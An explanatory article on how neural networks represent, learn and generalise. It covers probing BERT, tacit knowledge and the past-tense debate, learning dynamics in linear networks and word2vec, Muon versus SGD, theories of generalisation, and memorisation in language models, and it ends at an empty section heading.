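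In another of Harding's imagined cases, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents *waltzes* as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change the activation until the probes classified *waltzes* as a noun, without changing their other predictions. If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, that would show that the original activation had misrepresented the word. A probe alone could not establish this, because a wrong prediction might be the probe's own error.

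Researchers can also introduce an error on purpose and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the family tree network, they could give the generation unit its middle-generation value for Colin, who belongs to the youngest generation. The network's answer for his mother should then come from the grandparents' generation. Hinton's paper reports no such test, but later researchers ran similar ones on networks trained on board games. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines misrepresentation by this kind of intervention.

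*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include misrepresentation, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes findings about one task harder to extend to others.

### Lasting weights and passing activations

Probes and most ablations work on a network's temporary activations rather than its lasting weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* describes the weights as the network's only form of memory. The weights are dispositions in the philosopher's sense, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Saying that they encode Colin's generation means that they would produce a certain activity if Colin were the input.

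If a prompt states that Colin is Arthur's nephew, a researcher may be able to use a probe to recover the relationship from a language model's activations even though the weights contain nothing about Colin. The weights encode how to extract a relationship from a sentence, but the fact comes from the prompt. To show that the weights store a fact, the researcher has to leave it out of the prompt.

### Same outputs, different causes

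Two programs can give the past tense of the same 1,000 regular verbs in different ways. One uses a lookup table with an entry for each verb, such as *walk–walked* and *jump–jumped*. The other adds *-ed* to any verb it receives. Their outputs are identical as long as they receive only those 1,000 verbs.

Rumelhart and colleagues write that a network can be said to "know" the family tree facts if it produces the third term when given the first two. By that standard, both programs know the past tenses. Testing them on a held-out verb would distinguish them, but here, as in the symmetry experiment, nothing is held out, so any difference has to lie in how the programs produce their answers.

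The philosopher Gareth Evans described a similar case in 1981. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, and another has learned the 20 words. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if the second speaker forgets a name, they stop understanding ten sentences at once. This pattern of loss reveals that their understanding of those ten sentences had a shared cause, which their ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

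Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a system has without stating it. On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour that fits the rule. That state doesn't have to be a written version of the rule. The program that adds *-ed* meets this condition, because changing its ending to *-t* would change all 1,000 answers, but the table doesn't, because changing one entry changes only one answer.

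In 1990 Davies applied this account to neural networks and concluded that descriptions of them in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true, because a network's processing generally does not divide into parts that match the parts of a rule. But his criterion awkwardly puts a network with heavily shared weights in the same class as a lookup table, since neither has one state responsible for all the instances. Changing a single weight in the network can affect many answers, while changing an entry in the table affects only one.

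Some networks come closer to Davies's standard than others. Hinton describes how a unit in the middle of the family tree network could become active whenever the person is old and the relation is to someone of the same age, and then make old people more likely in the output. Such a unit would be a common cause of many answers. Researchers have also found shared mechanisms in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that certain features of their architecture allow large language models to acquire tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

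### No separate piece for each fact

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked where a network stores an individual fact. They used backpropagation to train a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge whether each of 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", was true or false. They could find no part of the network that stood for any one statement. Each judgement depended on many weights, each of which also contributed to many other judgements.

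They then trained another network on the same 16 statements plus one more. Adding a statement to a lookup table would add a single line. The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added statement. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of a particular fact caused a particular answer. The question does make sense for the table of past tenses, because the entry for *walk* caused the answer *walked* and the entry for *jump* played no part. Like the network, the program that adds *-ed* has no separate piece for each verb, but it has one identifiable piece that handles every verb.

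The network generalised even though it stored facts jointly. It had learned that dogs have fur, paws, fleas and legs, and that cats have fur, paws and fleas. When given "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data, it answered "true".

Ramsey and colleagues were mainly interested in human belief. In the common-sense view, beliefs are separate items, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They argued that if human memory worked like their network, which they did not claim, beliefs of this kind would not exist. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that the success of such networks would not threaten the common-sense view, even if that view is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour.

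The argument is about how facts are stored, and features can be stored differently. In Hinton's network, no unit stores "Colin has mother Victoria", but one unit encodes the generation of each of the 24 people. Ramsey and colleagues also discuss the objection that their network might store each fact separately in a way that isn't obvious from individual weights and units, which their experiment does not rule out.

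### Following a rule or fitting it

A system's behaviour can fit a rule that the system does not follow. A person who falls over obeys the law of gravity perfectly, but praising their mastery of it would be almost a joke, as *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* observes. The best-known dispute over this distinction in neural networks concerned the English past tense.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network had no hidden units and used an older learning rule than backpropagation. It learned both regular and irregular verbs, but for a time it added *-ed* to irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children start saying *comed* after they have been saying *came*. Psychologists had taken such errors as a sign that a child had discovered a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that rules could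 describe the behaviour of a mechanism that contained no explicit rule, and that children might learn language in the same way.

In a 1988 reply, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the regular rule applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, whereas the network could only link sounds with sounds. The network failed on about a third of the regular verbs it had not trained on, and for *mail* it produced *membled*. It also could not give different past tenses to *ring* and *wring*, which sound the same. Pinker and Prince attributed the network's childlike errors to its training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince found no such sudden change in what children hear.

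Pinker and Prince would say that the program that adds *-ed* follows the rule, because it has a slot that any verb can fill, while the table merely fits it. Davies would divide the two programs the same way, but he requires a common cause rather than a slot, so a set of weights could in principle count as tacit knowledge of the rule. Rumelhart and McClelland would say that the choice between a table and a written rule leaves out their own network, which had neither but still extended the regular pattern to many new verbs.

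Some of the faults Pinker and Prince found were specific to that network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network with hidden layers, trained by backpropagation, avoids many of them, and reported that it treated made-up verbs much as people do. A year later, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater repeated the made-up verb test with different random starting weights and found that how well the network matched people's answers varied from run to run. Even with all the runs combined, it matched them less well than an older model built from explicit rules.

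## Which regularities does training pick up first?

Pinker and Prince attributed the past-tense network's childlike errors to a sudden change in the verbs it was trained on. But a network can also go through a phase of such errors when its training data never change, because gradient descent often picks up strong, widely shared patterns before weaker ones. In the simplest network with a hidden layer, a short formula gives the order in which the network learns patterns and when it learns each one.

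That network is the two-layer linear network, which has two weight matrices, W₁ into the hidden units and W₂ out of them, and no nonlinear function. A single matrix could compute the same output, W₂W₁x, but the two-layer network learns differently because the effect of changing one layer depends on the weights in the other. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how such a network learns. They then used the solution in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) to explain how children come to sort living things into kinds.

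### Four items and seven properties

A small example in the style of theirs has four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The example gives each item one property of its own, although real roses have leaves. The network has an input unit for each item and an output unit for each property. Nothing in the data labels the canary and the salmon as animals.

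Any table of numbers is a sum of simpler tables called singular modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how strong it is. This table has four modes:

- The growth mode (s = √7, about 2.65) treats all the items alike. It gives each of them the average value of every property, which is 1 for growing, ½ for moving and for roots, and ¼ for the rest.
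- The animal–plant mode (s = √3, about 1.73) adds ½ to moving and subtracts ½ from roots for the canary and the salmon. It also adds ¼ to flying and swimming and subtracts ¼ from leaves and petals. For the oak and the rose, all the signs are reversed.
- The canary–salmon mode (s = 1) contrasts flying with swimming.
- The oak–rose mode (s = 1) contrasts leaves with petals.

The square of s measures how much of the table a mode accounts for. The squares are 7, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, the number of 1s in the table. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it involves all four items and six properties rather than two of each.

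### How one mode grows

In the network, a mode has two parts. Let a be the strength with which W₁ carries the mode's item pattern to the hidden units, and b the strength with which W₂ carries it on to the property pattern. Their product u = ab is the strength of the mode in the whole network, and the network has learned the mode when u equals s. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

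where t is the number of passes through the data times the learning rate. The factor s − ab is the error that remains. When a and b are both tiny, neither can grow quickly, because a change in one layer has little effect until the other layer has grown. If the two start out equal, their product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the solution, with u₀ as the starting value, is

u(t) = s·e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/u₀)

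This is an S-shaped curve. At first u grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s, then levels off as the error disappears. Growing from a small u₀ to s − u₀ takes about (1/s) × ln(s/u₀). The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

With u₀ and the learning rate both set to 0.001, the growth mode reaches half its full strength after about 1,490 passes and the animal–plant mode after about 2,150. The two finer modes take about 3,450. The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates canaries from salmon.

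The delay produces errors that no training example supports. The next table shows what the network would predict for the salmon if it had learned only the growth mode, both the growth and animal–plant modes, or all the modes.

| Salmon | Growth only | With animal–plant | All modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
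| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Has leaves | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In practice the modes overlap in time. As a result, with the same starting value and learning rate, the salmon's score for flying peaks at about 0.38, near pass 2,600, before it falls to zero. Each step reduces the total error over all items and properties, even while this prediction gets worse. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to that of children who believe worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from experience.

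A network with a single weight matrix never makes this mistake. Its modes all approach their final strength at the same proportional rate, and each is halfway there after about 693 passes at the same learning rate. The singular values of the data determine the order in which the two-layer network learns its modes only because that network has two layers.

The formula assumes small starting weights and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. The input condition holds when each item has its own input unit, as each person did in Hinton's family trees network, but not for photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The exact solution also requires starting weights that are aligned with the modes, so that the modes don't interfere. In simulations with small random starting weights, Saxe and colleagues found that the curves stayed close to the formula, though competition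 between modes delayed them somewhat.

Broad distinctions come first in this example because they are the strongest. The same is true of data that Saxe and colleagues generated by passing properties down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations. Narrow categories can be strong too, if their members share enough properties. In a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network can detect a category when the product of its number of items, its number of properties and a signal-to-noise ratio exceeds the square root of 1,000 × 1,600, or about 1,265. At a ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties is large enough, with a product of 1,600.

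### From saddle to saddle

The loss, measured as half the squared error summed over the table, starts near 6. It drops to about 2.5 when the network learns the growth mode, then to about 1 when it learns the animal–plant mode, and ends at 0. When the starting weights are very small, long plateaus separate these drops. On each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass. One saddle point is where all the weights are zero, and small starting weights put the network near it. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

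A two-layer linear network has no local minima worse than the best solution its hidden layer allows, so training can stall only at saddle points. The number of hidden units limits how many modes the network can store. With two hidden units, the network in the example would learn only the two strongest modes. It would distinguish animals from plants but give the same answers for the canary and the salmon, however long it trained.

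In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer linear networks on a target with five modes. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose mini-batches make each step noisy, the networks still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but took longer. The noise along each mode peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it.

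### Word vectors

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a model learns for each word. Word2vec, a well-known method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, trains a two-layer linear network to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other in text from random pairs. Adding and subtracting the resulting vectors can complete analogies, although the loss doesn't refer to analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for *man* from the one for *king* and adding the one for *woman* gives a point close to the vector for *queen*.

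Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what such a model learns and when. They used a close approximation to word2vec's loss and simplified how it weights different pairs of words. Training then amounts to fitting a table with a row and a column for every word, in which the entry for words i and j is

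M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The entry is 0 for unrelated words, about 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and −2 for words that never occur together. Starting from small weights, the model learns the modes of this table one at a time, strongest first, each along the same S-shaped curve as before. The derivation requires no assumptions about the text.

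The training text was 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers representing each word. The words closest to the strongest mode were names such as *jones*, *david* and *scott*, which suggests biography. Words about government, such as *council* and *republic*, came next, followed by words about geography, such as *located* and *north*. All three are common topics on Wikipedia. Around the hundredth mode, the closest words had no obvious theme. The approximation completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

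A distinction such as gender usually involves several modes. The difference between *man* and *woman* belongs to a family that also includes *king* minus *queen*. Karkada and colleagues found that the differences in such a family typically share a direction built from a handful of strong modes, along with variation that looks random. As training adds weaker modes, it first captures more of the shared direction and later adds mostly noise.

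*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why *king* minus *queen* resembles *man* minus *woman*. It treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine and royal, and assumes that each attribute multiplies the probability of meeting a given neighbouring word by its own factor, regardless of the word's other attributes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute adds its own direction to the word vectors. Changing masculine to feminine then moves *king* and *man* by the same amount in the same direction.

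Real words don't factor as neatly as they do in the model, but the model explains why analogies survive when researchers remove the data on how often a masculine word occurs with its feminine counterpart, such as *king* with *queen*. In the model, gender also affects how often each word occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, and that is enough to preserve the gender direction.

Other regularities form curves instead of single directions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that the modes of a co-occurrence table with this pattern are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle a year and places the twelve months on a circle, while weaker pairs cycle more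 often and add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The predicted shapes matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

With vectors of moderate length, the months still formed a circle after the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. The time of year affects the use of many other words, and the months' relations to those words keep the months in order.

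Large language models train on next-token prediction instead of pairs of nearby words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified version of that task and also finds concepts emerging as the main modes of the training data. The order in which the simplified model learns these modes depends on the loss. With a reweighted squared loss, it learned them all at the same time.

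### Lazy and rich training

Large starting weights can remove the order too. Suppose that in the animal example a starts at 10 and b at 0 for every mode. When a and b differ, their product follows

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

To learn the growth mode, b only has to reach about 0.26, and a barely moves. The factor a² + b² therefore stays close to 100 for every mode, and all the modes approach their final strengths at the same rate, as they do with a single matrix.

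This is an example of lazy training, in which the weights hardly change although the output changes a lot. Lazy training also occurs in very wide networks. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units with weights of about 1, and it adds up the units' contributions and divides the sum by 100, the square root of the width. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to grow by only 0.01, which requires each weight to change by about half a percent. If the network divides by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to grow by 1, so the weights must change by an amount comparable to their own size. Researchers call this rich training.

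Lazy networks keep nearly the same hidden activations throughout training. In the animal example with large starting weights, if the hidden activations for the canary and the salmon had a dot product of 0 before training, it would still be close to 0 afterwards. Rich training from tiny weights gives a dot product of about 0.59 for the canary and the salmon and about 0.23 for the canary and the oak, because the hidden layer has learned a feature that separates animals from plants. A lazy network can give the same correct answers, but it computes them from the features it started with.

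Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 ReLU units trained to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved.

Because a lazy network is almost linear in its weights, mathematicians can predict in detail how it trains and what errors it makes on new inputs. Those predictions often overstate how many examples an ordinary network needs, because it can learn features suited to its task. Lazy training may still describe some practical cases. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models comes close to it.

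### How far the order carries over to nonlinear networks

In 2013 Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear (tanh) network on 32 items with 1,000 properties arranged in a hierarchy. It learned the modes at about the times the linear theory predicted, though they warned that this probably depended on the problem. Research published in 2026 has found that the order carries over in some cases but not others.

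In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) studied networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. One of their targets was z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, in which each term builds on the one before. They replaced the network with a simpler model described by a few equations much like those for a and b. The equations predict that the loss falls in three steps, and the loss of the real networks roughly matched this, with steps at about the predicted times. Turnbull and colleagues found the agreement surprising because they had not derived the equations from the network. The predictions get worse when individual units specialise in a few inputs, which the simpler model can't represent.

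The number of outputs also affects whether features are learned one at a time. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions and a single output, trained on a target that combines several features. The features left the first saddle together rather than one by one, growing in proportions that the target and the inputs had fixed in advance. When its weights are close to zero, such a network is nearly linear, and a linear map to one output has only one mode, however many features contribute to it. The result covers only the first escape, so it doesn't rule out later stages.

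Rawal and DeWeese also calculated how long the first plateau lasts. It depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. If two layers start at a small scale ε, the time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. If three do, it grows as 1/ε, and if four do, as 1/ε². With four such layers, reducing the starting scale tenfold would make the plateau about a hundred times longer. Since developers stop training at some point, a network may never learn a feature that it would pick up only after a long plateau.

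*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in deeper networks, the order in which regularities are learned starts afresh at each layer. Under its assumptions of very small starting weights and layer-by-layer training, a layer favours the directions in its incoming activations whose values, or squared values, correlate most strongly with the label. The next layer does the same with the features found so far. A pattern too complicated to show up as a simple correlation in the pixels can therefore show up as one a few layers later.

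They turned this account into a procedure that selects features without backpropagation. In telling animals from vehicles in small photographs, it had a lower test error than layer-by-layer gradient descent when there were few examples and few training steps. That supports the account for the early part of training. Simon and colleagues note that each of the nonlinear models researchers can currently solve describes only part of the behaviour, and that no single framework covers all of these models.

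### Muon and the loss of order

The learning rule also affects which regularities a network picks up first. Muon, a rule that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become popular because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it to train its V4 language model. At each step, Muon takes the update that gradient descent with momentum would make to a weight matrix, breaks it into singular modes and sets all their strengths to about 1. Weak modes then grow as fast as strong ones.

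In the animal example, an idealised version of Muon with a learning rate of 0.001 and starting weights near zero would raise a and b by 0.001 per pass for every mode. Their product u would grow as the square of the number of passes, so a mode would reach its full strength, s, after √s/0.001 passes. This would take 1,000 passes for the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes, about 1,320 for the animal–plant mode and about 1,630 for the growth mode. All four modes would grow at the same rate, so the finest distinctions, which have the smallest s, would be complete first.

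Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested how the choice of optimizer affects which features networks rely on. They trained image networks on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each picture, in a position that depended on the digit. The pixel is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. The researchers also tested the networks on pictures with the pixel in the position for a different digit. At the end of training, the SGD network chose the digit that matched the shape more often than the one that matched the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite.

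SGD's advantage depended on the brightness of the pixel. When Dragutinović and colleagues made it bright enough, Muon did better than SGD on digits without the pixel. They attribute this to SGD concentrating on the stronger feature, which helps if that is the shape and hurts if it is the pixel, whereas Muon learns both. Earlier studies had argued that SGD's preference for simple solutions makes it more prone to spurious features than Muon, but these results suggest that neither method is safer in general.

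Muon did worse in two tests that required a shared pattern. In one, a linear network had to map four numbers to four outputs. It had seven input channels, each with its own code for the numbers, and seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of channels. Trained with SGD, the network also produced the right outputs for the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the task needs. Trained with the idealised version of Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but failed on most of the rest.

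In the other test, small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The one trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon could not.

These networks are tiny. Other researchers have found that learning all modes at once helps with features that are rare in the training data. Making the network learn its weights in stages fixed Muon's failure to generalise, but presenting the examples in a planned order did not. Researchers don't yet know how to keep SGD training stable for large models, so going back to it is not a simple alternative at that scale.

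## Why do trained networks learn rules and not only memorise examples?

As the Muon experiments showed, a network can fit its training data and still fail on new cases. Many settings of the weights fit a training set perfectly, and some do little more than store the answers. Yet ordinary training tends to reach weights that generalise.

### Random labels

A network's size does not explain why it learns rules rather than only memorising examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a copy with random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, got every training image right in both cases. On test images, it scored 85.75% after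 training on the true labels and 9.78%, about as well as guessing, after training on the random ones.

Random labels made training only slightly slower. With the true labels, weight decay and randomly cropped training images raised test accuracy to 89.05%, so most of the network's ability to generalise did not depend on these two techniques.

Classical learning theory explains good test results by limited capacity. If a family of functions is too limited to fit random labels, a member that fits real labels has probably captured a real pattern. The theory's guarantees hold for every function in the family and for any data, including the random labels, on which this network's accuracy falls from 100% in training to 10% in testing. Guarantees loose enough to allow that drop are of no use for the real labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*,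 point out that the experiment does not refute the theory, because the network never met the theory's conditions.

A network that memorises its training examples can still learn something general about its inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels could help a network learn real labels on new images afterwards, although in some conditions it made that learning worse.

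According to all the main explanations, something biases networks towards simple functions among those that fit the data. The explanations differ on the source of this bias and on how "simple" is defined.

### The path that training takes

When several sets of weights fit the training data, the learning rule determines which one a linear model reaches. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Every update is a multiple of the inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1:2, and training ends at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all, 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0), even though the loss does not penalise large weights. Networks with more layers show a similar effect when they learn strong, shared patterns before weak ones.

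Dragutinović and colleagues' comparison of Muon with SGD is good evidence for this explanation, because changing the learning rule alone changed how well the network generalised. But the exact results cover only linear models and a few simple nonlinear ones. Small weights are also not always the right ones. If the true rule in the example were 5x₁, the solution (1, 2) would fit the training example but give wrong answers on almost all other inputs.

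### How much of the weight space each function fills

Simple functions may have an advantage before training starts. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) examined how often randomly chosen weights produce each possible function. The probability of producing a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how far a compression method could shorten the list of the function's outputs.

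However, each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that in ordinary networks the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so the total probability at each level of complexity stays about the same. If the probability of each function fell by a factor of only 2^0.9 per bit, functions 50 bits more complex would together be 32 times as likely, and a network would easily learn a complicated function that happened to fit the training examples.

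Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output. Training on 64 of the 128 possible input patterns leaves 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, functions that fit, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other patterns. To weaken the networks' bias towards simple functions, they used tanh units and increased the spread of the starting weights eightfold. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but the network now typically learned functions more complex than the target. It generalised much worse than the original network when the target was simple, and both did poorly when the target was very complex.

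Larger starting weights also affect how training proceeds, so this comparison alone does not isolate the bias. Better evidence comes from a calculation that involves no training. For each level of complexity, it multiplies the probability that random weights produce a function of that complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found. On this account, SGD behaves roughly like drawing random weights until some fit the training data.

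The image networks that Mingard and colleagues tested were too large for this calculation, but weakening the bias hurt their performance too. Mingard and colleagues offer the account to explain why large networks generalise at all. They expect the features that SGD learns to help explain why some networks do much better than others.

### A guarantee from compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model can be free to fit anything as long as it has a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that is larger for higher powers. The polynomial fits a straight line if the data lie on one, and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. It can also fit pure noise, so Zhang and colleagues' result is not unique to neural networks.

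An older theorem turns this preference into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of bits in a compressed description of the trained network. Take 50,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05. If the network compresses to 4,000 bits, its true error is at most about 16.7%. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to contain those labels, which take about 166,000 bits. Its bound is 107%, which is no guarantee at all. The theorem therefore separates the two networks that capacity could not. Wilson reports that researchers have reached a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

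The compression scheme must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bound is tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen scheme, which is an assumption about the data. The bound can certify that a particular network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training found a compressible network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more biased towards compressible solutions. One clue is that flat solutions, whose weights can change a little without raising the loss much, take up more of the space of weights as networks grow.

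### The geometry of the loss

Flat solutions need less precise weights, which makes them easier to compress. But the curvature of the loss, the usual measure of flatness, can be misleading. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature without changing the function the network computes.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses a measure called the learning coefficient, λ, which such rescaling does not affect. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Suppose the target is zero and the loss is the squared error. If a model's output is a single weight w, its loss is w². If the signal passes through two weights that both equal w, the output is w² and the loss is w⁴. For ε = 0.0001, w can range from −0.01 to 0.01 in the first model and from −0.1 to 0.1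 in the second. Their learning coefficients are ½ and ¼. The lower the coefficient, the larger the volume of low-loss weights around the solution.

The theory ranks solutions by n × loss + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples, λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower score is better. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its score and the lower coefficient subtracts 69, so the simpler solution ranks better. Above about 9,100 examples, the more accurate solution ranks better. Simplicity here is defined by geometry, so it doesn't require choosing a compression scheme.

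The proof covers weights drawn at random in proportion to how well they fit a large dataset, so applying it to SGD requires a further argument. The exact coefficient is known only for fairly simple models, and researchers must estimate it for large networks.

### Where the explanations disagree

If generalisation depends on the path of training, changing the learning rule should change how well a network generalises, but if networks learn simple functions because these fill most of the space of possible weights, almost any method that finds a low loss should work. Wilson cites experiments in which large image networks generalised nearly as well without the noise of mini-batches. In others, researchers drew random weights until they found some with a low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. Networks can therefore generalise without gradient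 descent, at least on problems small enough for guessing to work.

The Muon result shows that a learning rule can still undo the bias towards simplicity. The two findings are compatible if the space of weights creates a general bias towards simplicity and the learning rule strengthens or weakens it. The compression bound cannot show how much each contributes, because it applies to the finished network however it was found. Singular learning theory predicts that the favoured solution can change abruptly as the amount of data grows.

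### How much a language model can memorise

Language models both memorise and generalise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit on memorising by training small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They calculated how many bits each model would save when used to compress the strings. As the number of strings grew, the total saved levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

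Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model stores about 2 bits per weight when it has seen each made-up fact 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with another estimate to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

For real text, Morris and colleagues defined memorisation as what a model stored beyond the general patterns learned by a larger model trained on more data. Models mostly memorised small datasets. Loss on new text was highest when the dataset's size was close to the model's capacity, and it fell quickly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. They mention one theory that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation.

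Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. If the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter applied to Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, the network could store nearly 6 million bits, about 36 times what it would need to memorise the CIFAR-10 labels. Yet it still generalised when trained on the true labels.

Large language models have little room to memorise their training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 1.5 trillion bits, or 0.1 bits for each token it was trained on. But models don't spread their memory evenly across the text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, correctly completed 40% of passages from its training data when prompted with their openings. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other web text, completed about 6%, so most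 of GPT-Neo's success must have come from memory rather than from being good at predicting text.

### Removing the memorised part

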